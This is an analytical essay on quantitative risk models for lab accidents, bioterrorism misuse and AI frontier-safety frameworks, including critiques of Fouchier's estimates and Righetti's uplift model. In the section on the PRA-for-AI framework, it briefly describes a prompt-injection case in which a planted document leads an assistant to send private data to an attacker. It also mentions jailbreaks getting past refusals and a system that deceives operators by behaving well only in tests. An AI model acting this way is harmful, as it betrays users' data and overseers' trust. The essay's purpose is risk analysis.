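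Ron Fouchier, who had run the Dutch experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, reached a very different answer. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), argued that these figures described ordinary laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. He estimated that his laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years, and an infection that spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years. The difference from Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate is a factor of about 40 million:

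| Fouchier's change | Reason he gave | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting record | No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years; his laboratory has ten workers | 14 times |
| Stricter containment | Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccination | About 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | About 80% effective | 5 times |
| Less infectious patients | Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times |
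| Quarantine | One contact instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Less transmissible virus | It is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times |

The first four rows lower the chance of an infection by a factor of 2,000, and the last three lower the chance that it spreads by a factor of 20,000, so the chance of spread accounts for more of the gap. The number of deaths accounts for none of the gap, since the 33 billion years refers only to an infection that spreads. Fouchier thought the assumed death rates were unrealistic but gave no figure of his own.

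### Safeguards that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed most of these reductions. Fouchier had acknowledged that nobody knew how much his containment measures helped and had assumed a factor of at least ten. They called both this factor and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought clinical data supported at most a five- to eightfold reduction in the infectiousness of vaccinated and treated patients, not a hundredfold reduction. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

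They also objected to his starting record on statistical grounds. If no infections occur in n laboratory-years, the true annual rate could still be as high as 3/n, since a rate that high would produce no infections 5% of the time. For 2,044 laboratory-years this upper limit is 0.15%, so the absence of viral infections is compatible with a rate close to the original 0.2%.

The most damaging objection concerned accidents outside Fouchier's laboratory. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they did not realise what it was. The recipients had no reason to take the precautions on Fouchier's list. Reactor safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one mistake makes the sealed cabinets, the vaccination, the drugs and the quarantine ineffective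 at the same time.

Even a rare mistake of this kind would account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose infections occur at the original rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, and one in 1,000 happens in another laboratory that takes none of these precautions, where each infection has a 5% chance of spreading. Those infections alone would cause an outbreak once in 10 million laboratory-years, 3,300 times as often as Fouchier's total estimate, and making his own laboratory safer would not reduce that risk.

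Infections inside the laboratory raise a similar problem, because the drugs and quarantine that together cut Fouchier's estimate 500-fold both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the combined reduction is less than tenfold. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated outbreaks that start with a laboratory infection and assumed that health authorities would respond to the infections they detected. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that much of the risk in that simulation came from undetected infections.

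Fouchier was right that an average of many laboratories may not describe an unusually careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that risk estimates should take the extra precautions into account, but left impartial assessors to decide by how much. The record also provides little evidence of how often influenza would spread from an infected worker. American laboratories reported 11 infections across all levels of containment from 2004 to 2010. None spread to anyone else, but none involved a virus. SARS, a viral disease, did cause outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

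Fouchier claimed that the virus would spread less well in people than in ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if results in ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are also less useful. For example, if only one altered strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three in four of the strains that health officials identified as threats from the results would be harmless.

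Fouchier also argued that a natural influenza pandemic is much more likely than one from a laboratory, because natural ones happen about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, one laboratory would add only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points to that. But Klotz counted 14 laboratories doing this kind of work in 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). Together they would add about 0.1 to 1.4 points a year, which at the upper end is almost half the natural rate.

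Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Fouchier's career depended on these experiments and Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning against them. In October 2014, the US government had stopped funding such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, pending an independent study of the risks and benefits, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016).

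### Gryphon Scientific's comparison

The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to do the study. After eight months of work, Casagrande (2016) presented the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a report of about a thousand pages. Klotz (2015) addressed only the chapter on accidents in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, and complained that outsiders had less than a month to comment before the board met.

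Gryphon Scientific used fault trees and event trees to trace how incidents such as spills could lead to an infection or release. It represented most uncertain failure rates as ranges. Gryphon's *Supplemental Information* explains that when the analysts knew the typical rate as well as the extremes, they used a triangular distribution that peaked at the typical rate. If the range covered more than a factor of ten, they used a logarithmic scale.

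The choice of scale can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose analysts know only that a safeguard fails somewhere between once in 10,000 and once in 100 times. If they spread the probability evenly on an ordinary scale, the average failure rate is about 1 in 200. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1 in 465. For a chain of five such safeguards, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 70.

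The study mainly estimated how much more dangerous it was to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that too much basic data was missing for an absolute estimate. They argued that researchers could collect most of it with funding. For instance, nobody had good figures for how often laboratory workers make particular mistakes, although researchers could measure this much as engineers measure the failure rate of a pump.

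Comparing two viruses avoids some of these gaps because the unknown quantities cancel. Suppose a modified virus is twice as likely to spread as the natural one and kills five times as many people. It is then ten times as risky, whether workers become infected once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could all have accepted such a ratio and still disagreed, since a tenfold increase may be acceptable when the original risk is negligible but not when it is large. The infection rates also no longer cancel if scientists handle the modified virus more carefully, as Fouchier said they did.

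In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie drew on Gryphon's work for an annual probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that a laboratory accident in the United States would start a pandemic. The upper end is similar to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory. Even the lower end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory, a gap too large to be explained by differences in the number of laboratories. The range spans a factor of 50, and it is also limited by the missing data that had led Gryphon to prefer comparisons to absolute estimates.

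Gryphon treated deliberate misuse separately and called that part of its work only "semi-quantitative". The laboratory records that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier argued over document accidents and give no rate for theft or sabotage. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported Gryphon's conclusion that misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents, and doubled the accident figure to include it. The doubling therefore rests on a qualitative judgement. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research took place in the United States, and arrived at a worldwide figure of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

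### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to assess misuse without estimating how often it would happen. They asked whether an amateur biologist, a disgruntled scientist or a hostile government would most likely be responsible if a biological attack occurred. Amateurs are numerous but have little chance of carrying out such an attack, while the few hostile governments are much more capable.

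They used a risk chain, a sequence of steps that an attacker must complete one after another. For each class of actor, the expected number of successful attacks is:

number of actors × chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × … × chance of passing the last step

Sandberg and Nelson gave each actor a level of "power", meaning resources and skill, instead of sorting actors into a few classes. They assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as power rises, following a power law. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest.

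Two classes are enough to show the effect. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors, each with a 90% chance. (These numbers are invented, and assume that every actor tries once.)

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
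| 8 | 0.0001 | 4.3 |

Each extra step removes 90% of the weak actors' successes but only 10% of the strong actors'. With five steps, a successful attack would come from a strong actor about 98% of the time, although weak actors outnumber strong ones by 1,000 to one. With three steps, it would more likely come from a weak actor. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, a powerful actor was the more likely culprit when the chain was long, but weaker actors quickly overtook powerful ones as the number of steps fell. Like Gryphon's ratios, this result does not depend on the overall frequency of attacks, because reducing both groups' successes by the same factor does not change their shares.

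The result depends heavily on the chance of passing each step. If that chance rises from 10% to 25% for the weak actors, their expected successes over five steps rise from 0.1 to almost 10, more than the strong actors achieve. Later models of biological attacks represent the effect of AI by raising probabilities of this kind.

Sandberg and Nelson found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. If 10,000 weak actors each had a 90% chance of passing each of four steps but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the fifth, they would achieve 6.6 successes on average. Making the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 10, but improving the odds on the hard step to 1 in 100 would raise it to 66.

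The average for a class can hide the few people most likely to succeed. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 weak actors are trained scientists with a 90% chance at each step, and the rest have a 9.2% chance. The average is still 10%, but the expected number of successes over five steps rises from 0.1 to 59, nearly all of them by the scientists. A continuous scale of power avoids grouping these scientists with amateurs, but the answer then depends on how quickly the number of actors falls as power rises, and there is little evidence about that.

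Differences in willingness to attack could also reverse the conclusion. Governments can attack more easily than amateurs, but they have more to lose from retaliation or from an epidemic that reaches their own people. If the strong actors in the example were 100 times less willing to try than the weak ones, their expected successes over five steps would fall from 5.9 to 0.06, below the weak actors' 0.1. The model also leaves out attackers who adapt, such as by looking for a route with fewer steps. It counts attacks rather than deaths, so a strong actor could cause most of the harm even if weak actors carried out most of the attacks.

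## The first frameworks for AI, 2023 to 2025

In Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain, the likelihood of a successful attack depends on the chance that the attacker passes each step. An AI system that answers technical questions or writes software might raise that chance. In 2023, the companies that build the most capable systems began to publish plans to address this danger. They promised to test what each new system could do and to add safeguards if its abilities were too dangerous, but they did not try to estimate how likely an attack was.

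### Test first, then add safeguards

Anthropic published the first such plan in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. Sixteen developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published more plans of this kind (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

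The plans differ in detail but share a basic approach. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises extra safeguards. A system might cross one if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer then tests the system. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. In others, experts try to get dangerous help from the system, or researchers compare volunteers who have access to it with volunteers who do not. If the system crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft.

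American reactor regulators worked in a similar way before PRA, when they required plants to survive a fixed list of accidents.

### A capability is not a risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability test score is one input to a risk model, which should estimate the amount of harm and its likelihood. Both also depend on who might attack, what they would attack, and what has to happen between the AI system's answer and the harm.

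Suppose two systems cross the threshold with the same score on a test of hacking skill. Anyone can use the first, while only 500 vetted security specialists can use the second. The first is probably much more dangerous.

The threshold also doesn't measure how much a safeguard achieves. Suppose criminals use the first system in 40 serious attacks a year, and each has a 5% chance of success, so two succeed on average. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten would reduce that to one success every five years. That might be acceptable if each success cost $1 million, but not if it blacked out a city. The developer would install the filter in either case, and could truthfully report that it had followed its policy without knowing any of these numbers.

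Engineers call the risk before safeguards the inherent risk and the risk that remains afterwards the residual risk. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, a former ExxonMobil engineer said they knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk. MIRI is hardly neutral, since its staff argue against building superhuman AI, but a single published estimate would have been enough to prove the engineer wrong.

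Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also object that developers sort risks into a few coarse levels and mostly judge their own results. They add that developers test for abilities a system already shows, which gives little warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A developer can test an AI system's capabilities and give the same test to its next system, and outsiders can repeat it. But nobody can rerun a year to see how often criminals would have misused a system. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. In their comparison of nine assessment methods, they rate PRA high on seven of nine criteria but low on objectivity, where they rate benchmarks with private questions high.

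A test can sometimes rule out an attack without a risk model. If an attack depends on the AI system's help at some step, and the system cannot give that help, the attack will fail whatever the attackers intend. However, a system's failure on a test does not prove that it cannot help. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers can only show that a system is at least as capable as their results, because a more skilful user might get more out of it.

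The test shows whether a system has crossed the threshold. It does not measure how many people would misuse the system, how many of them the safeguards would stop, or how much harm the rest would do. The reply is therefore a good defence of thresholds as an alarm, but it does not show how much the safeguards help.

### Searching for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit, published their framework in April 2025. Besides misuse, it covers accidents and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. Assessors record their work in a spreadsheet. They first choose a time frame, such as one year or five, and note which version of the system they are assessing and how much access they have to it.

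They then look for hazards under four headings:

| Heading | What assessors examine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning, using software tools |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows that could be dangerous | Cybersecurity, biology, psychology |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow | Internet access, speed, who may use it |
| Impact domains | Who or what could suffer | Privacy, infrastructure, ecosystems |

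The headings divide into ten groups and about 60 narrower aspects. Assessors take one aspect at a time and imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. For example, if a system knew a great deal about software flaws but had no internet access, they would ask what new harm would become possible if someone connected it. This is called bottleneck analysis because assessors look for the one limitation that currently prevents a harm.

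For each aspect, assessors also consider harm from competence, such as a well-planned fraud, and harm from incompetence, such as bad advice to the operator of a power plant. A more thorough assessment also examines pairs of aspects. Ten groups make only 45 pairs, but 60 aspects make about 1,800. There are too many larger combinations to examine, so for those the assessors rely on threats that somebody has already thought of.

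Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that nobody can list every hazard, a complaint also made about the Reactor Safety Study. Their headings make it harder to ignore a whole class of hazards, as Rasmussen's team nearly did with fires. But a completed list shows only that the assessors looked under each heading, and they may still have missed the worst scenario there.

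Assessors next trace a path from each hazard to its harm. They can work forward from something the system can do, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions to the collection that an AI assistant searches. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

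The PRA for AI project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests jailbreaking (getting past an AI system's built-in refusals) as an initiating event for such a path.

Some paths to harm continue far beyond the computer, and Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 ways in which a harm can spread or grow. In "accrual", an event that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over enough years. A 1% chance each year, for example, adds up to almost 10% over a decade. In "correlation", a fault that looks minor in one test affects many users at once. These descriptions may help assessors notice effects they would have missed, but most have no equation. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors will usually have to judge the social steps themselves, because measurements are hard to get.

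### Bands for likelihood and harm

Since the estimates are so uncertain, assessors place them in broad bands. Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from certainty down to 1 in 10, and level 7 covers 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100. The bands continue by factors of ten to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for things that are practically impossible. According to MIRI, industrial engineers also round probabilities to the nearest power of ten when they have hundreds of risks to compare.

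There are six levels of severity, which assessors can measure in deaths, money, lost jobs or other kinds of damage:

| Severity level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion |

These bands span more than a factor of ten and widen as the harm grows. Level 5 covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, so a disaster that killed 4 million people would get the same severity level as one that killed 400 million.

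The table also seems to contain a misprint. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage. At that rate, level 4 should start at $400 billion, not $40 billion. A cyber attack that cost $100 billion would be level 4 in the printed table but level 3 if the higher figure is correct.

### From a misuse scenario to the report card

To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, assessors break it into steps and combine their probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version:

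P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

They do not follow any scenario all the way to a risk level, so the scenario below is an illustration with invented numbers. A criminal gang uses an AI system to write messages that trick hospital staff into revealing their passwords. The gang then locks the hospitals' computers and demands a ransom, and some patients die because their treatment is delayed. Assessors could find this hazard under the system's knowledge of psychology.

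The assessors choose a time frame of one year. After testing the system, they are 90% sure that it can write such messages well enough. They put the chance that a gang uses it in this way during the year at 20%. The first two factors multiply to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The third depends on how many deaths the assessors have in mind, so they consider three possible outcomes:

| Deaths | Chance if a gang misuses the system | Chance during the year | Likelihood level | Severity level | Risk level |
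|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 10% | 1.8% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 to 699 | 2% | 0.36% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 700 to 39,999 | 0.1% | 0.018% | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The risk level in the last column comes from a chart in the framework that assigns a number from 0 to 9 to each combination of likelihood and severity. All three outcomes are at level 4.

The 20% is the hardest figure to defend. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, and say that assessors could use this as partial evidence. It is only partial because a gang can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. The test also does not measure how many gangs want to attack hospitals.

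The spreadsheet then produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. The hospital scenario would put a 4 in its group's row, unless another scenario in that group scored higher. The card also sorts the results by six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate grid counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log records the assessors' reasoning.

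If the developer improves its safeguards and halves the chance of misuse, from 20% to 10%, the first and third outcomes fall to risk level 3. The second, at 0.18%, stays in the same band, so the report card still shows a 4. If the safeguards cut misuse tenfold, all three outcomes would fall to level 3. A reader can find the smaller improvement in the log if the assessors recorded their calculations, but someone who sees only the card has much the same problem as with a capability threshold.

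The card also takes the highest risk in each group instead of adding the risks together. If there were ten unrelated scenarios like the one in the second row of the table, the chance of at least one occurring during the year would be about 3.5%. That would be risk level 5, but the card would still show 4. The grid would at least show that there were ten such scenarios. DHS similarly did not add up the chances of an escape from its Kansas laboratory.

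Assessors use the highest figure because averaging would hide the worst dangers behind many trivial ones. For the same reason, they use the highest estimate when members of a team still disagree after comparing their arguments. But a team that looks harder and finds more scenarios tends to report a higher risk, so a comparison of two AI systems is fair only if the assessors put similar effort into both.

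The card also gives no range of uncertainty. If the 20% and the 2% in the example could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the chance of 20 to 699 deaths could be anywhere from 0.04% to about 3.2%, and the risk level anywhere from 3 to 5. Wisakanto and colleagues leave error bars to future research.

Finally, somebody else has to decide whether level 4 is acceptable. The engineer writing for MIRI estimates that oil and gas companies routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death from any single hazard. The 1.8% chance of 1 to 19 deaths in the example is 180 times that, though the benefits to weigh against the danger may differ between a refinery and an AI system.

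### How an AI system differs from a reactor

Wisakanto and colleagues give three main reasons why engineers cannot simply apply reactor methods to AI: an AI system has no separable parts with known failure rates, its behaviour changes with its circumstances and with each update, and it can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

These differences matter less when the AI system is one input to a human plan than when it acts by itself.

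One example is the lack of separable parts in AI systems. An engineer can diagram a power grid, look up how often each transformer fails, and calculate how often the power will go out. Developers cannot do this for an AI system because they do not assemble it from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues describe such systems as "grown" because a computer adjusts billions of numbers until they fit the training data, and nobody fully knows what the resulting system will do.

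But researchers can build a misuse model without such an account. They need to estimate how much the system helps an attacker at each step, and they can do that from outside by comparing people who use the system with people who don't. Engineers likewise count how often a pump fails without modelling the structure of its metal. The opacity is a much greater problem when predicting whether an AI system would deceive its operators, since the system might behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

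Opacity weakens one part of a misuse model, the estimate of how well the safeguards work. An AI system learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, and its developer cannot inspect the refusals as an engineer inspects a valve. Every copy of the system also has the same weaknesses, so the safeguards can fail in many places for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. If ten gangs each had a separate 30% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of all ten succeeding would be close to zero, but if one gang published a method that worked for everyone, that chance could be as high as 30%. Wisakanto and colleagues say that researchers still need better ways to model failures that several AI systems share.

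AI developers also cannot yet give the kind of guarantee that supports risk calculations in aviation, where no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst AI risks, but think these guarantees will require new kinds of AI systems whose behaviour engineers can prove.

Changes in an AI system's behaviour directly affect models of its misuse. If a new version of the system raised the chance of 20 to 699 deaths after misuse from 2% to 6%, the chance of that many deaths from misuse during the year would rise from 0.36% to 1.1%, and the risk level from 4 to 5. Reactor owners also have to update their PRAs when they replace equipment, but an AI developer may release several new versions in a year. If outsiders can download and retrain a system, they may remove its refusals altogether, so attackers would be using a different system from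 the one the assessors examined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a new assessment after a major update or the discovery of a new way to exploit the system, but this helps only if the assessors can finish before the next update.

The ability to find unlisted ways to fail is mainly a concern with AI systems that act by themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues have in mind a system that pursues its goal by a route its designers never expected. In a misuse scenario, the human attacker already looks for unexpected routes, a problem the National Research Council raised when it criticized the BTRA. AI could make this existing problem worse by suggesting routes the attacker would not have thought of.

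The framework does not solve that problem either. As in the BTRA, experts supply the probability that somebody will misuse the system. That probability may well change when the developer adds a safeguard, because the gang could switch to a competitor's AI system or write the messages itself.

For the same reason, the product of the three probabilities is not the risk that the AI system adds. Suppose the gang would have attacked the hospitals anyway, with a 1.5% chance of killing 20 to 699 people instead of 2%. Withdrawing the system would remove only a quarter of the 0.36%. To judge whether its safeguards were worthwhile, a developer would need to estimate the risk both with and without the system.

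Safety engineers also usually have years or decades of failure data, whereas AI developers have benchmarks, as MIRI puts it. The lack of failure data weakens both kinds of model. Police and insurance records contain some information about human attackers, but there are no comparable records of advanced AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe.

### Use on real systems

No published assessment of a real AI system seems to have used the framework. Its developers released an early version of the spreadsheet in November 2024 and described it in the 2025 paper as undergoing "initial user testing". They said they planned to publish case studies. Experts in other high-risk fields had reviewed the method and liked how it broke scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to train assessors in estimating probabilities. A year after the spreadsheet's release, the PRA for AI website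 still offered the same version and listed no applications.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues called the framework "robust and defensible" in a paper that drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-authored the paper, so this judgement is not independent. They describe the framework without mentioning any system that has been assessed with it, and the two leading proposals they chose to compare were both by other researchers.

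Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and depend on assessors who are competent, honest and free of bad incentives. An obvious first test of reproducibility would be for two teams to assess the same AI system separately. DHS's two assessments of its Kansas laboratory differed by a factor of about 1,100, or three likelihood levels on this scale, even though they concerned a building with detailed plans and a virus that scientists had studied for decades.

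## From laboratory tests to expected deaths, 2025 to 2026

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework for any danger from AI and left its users to supply the numbers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only bioterrorism and estimated every number needed to get from a laboratory test of an AI system to deaths per year. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI.

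The danger is an epidemic started on purpose by a lone attacker, which includes groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to improve their chances. He left out governments, well-funded groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

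### Six parameters

The model is a risk chain that builds on Sandberg and Nelson's:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with nobody trying to stop them.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, including the police.
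- R is the chance that a person puts at least a month of work into such an attack in a given year.
- E is the chance that the virus, once released, causes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths in that epidemic.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. An arrow in the table marks a value that changes when an AI system can coach people through laboratory work and planning.

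| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: success in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: success outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million deaths for all three groups, with or without AI.

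A has the best evidence. Righetti counted American degrees, scaled the figures up to the whole world and excluded people who could not afford the equipment.

L is much harder to estimate. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought that most novices could succeed. In the only published estimate he found, 12 experts consulted by Rose and colleagues in 2024 gave novices a 0 to 5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75%. He also used a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked about success after different lengths of effort.

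The length of effort matters because most people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The median expert in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining the two gives:

0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

The terms cover people who quit after three to six months, those who quit after six to twelve, and those who continue for at least a year. The last group contributes more than half of the 1%.

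The O row in the summary tables gives success rates, but the tables mislabel it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". Under that label, the authorities would stop 67% of the PhDs but only 26% of the science graduates. In the section that derives the parameter, Righetti calls nearly the same figures (65%, 26% and 26%) success rates, and expects PhDs to do better than the others. He also uses the figure for PhDs as a success rate, multiplying 33,000 PhDs who succeed in the laboratory by 65% to get 22,000 who could carry out the whole plan. The figures also vary within the report. The executive summary gives 33% for the two larger groups, and the text at one point mentions 50%.

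Righetti raised O above his estimate for the general population because a novice who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely than other novices to complete the remaining steps.

The evidence for R is the weakest. Righetti compared past attempts to obtain biological and chemical weapons, other rare violence such as assassination attempts on US presidents, and the number of people whose beliefs might justify mass killing. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 attempts per million people a year, and he suspected that they had misread the question. He set the rate for PhDs at ten times the rate for science graduates because PhDs know more about the possibility and are more likely to succeed.

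E is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which Righetti rounded to 20%. For D, he used the record of natural epidemics. The average death toll depends heavily on the few largest epidemics. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

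### From the trial to the death toll

Righetti defines the AI scenario by two test results. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, science graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges appointed by the US national security community score the plans 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier exercise by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research institute.

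He then ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations, with these results (90% ranges in brackets):

| Result | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

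Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the annual chance would rise to 1.3% and expected deaths to about 52,000. All these figures assume that developers and governments add no new safeguards.

GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different figures: a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion. It attributes them to the author, but the two probabilities match the median answers of the people who reviewed his model.

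The point values in the first table allow a check by hand. For the baseline, the expected number of successful releases per year is:

- PhDs: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0060
- Science graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million = 0.0016
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.26 × 0.01 per million = 0.0005

They sum to 0.0081. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% a year, close to the published 0.15%. But multiplying 0.16% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the published figure. The same calculation with AI gives 1.14% and 28,000 deaths, again about twice the published figure.

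The main reason is that 2.5 million is an average and the published results are medians. Righetti's 90% range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 million. With 1 million in place of 2.5 million, the hand calculation gives 1,600 deaths without AI and 11,400 with it, slightly below the published figures. For the scenario with more dangerous viruses, D ranges from 100,000 to 100 million. The middle value, 3.2 million, gives 54,000 deaths, close to the published 52,000.

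This matters because "expected deaths" normally means the average, which is also the figure needed to compare the danger with the cost of a safeguard. If the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published ranges imply averages of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without AI and about 60,000 to 80,000 with it. The increase would then be at least 50,000 a year instead of 12,000, and its dollar value would rise in proportion.

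### What the trial would not measure

Righetti changes several parameters in response to the trial, although the trial would measure only one of them. The next table adds his changes one by one, using the same hand calculation.

| Change (each row includes those above) | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
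| Everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Science graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The measured effect nearly triples the risk, and the assumed effects more than double it again. A trial of science graduates gives no direct evidence about biologists or about the number of people who want to attack. The assumed effects are still plausible, because an AI system that can teach a physics graduate to do laboratory work would probably help a biologist too, and people may be more willing to try something that has become easier.

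The planning test does not affect the numbers because Righetti leaves O unchanged. Better planning should raise O, but AI coaching would also bring in people less able than the few novices who succeed without it, which should lower O. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

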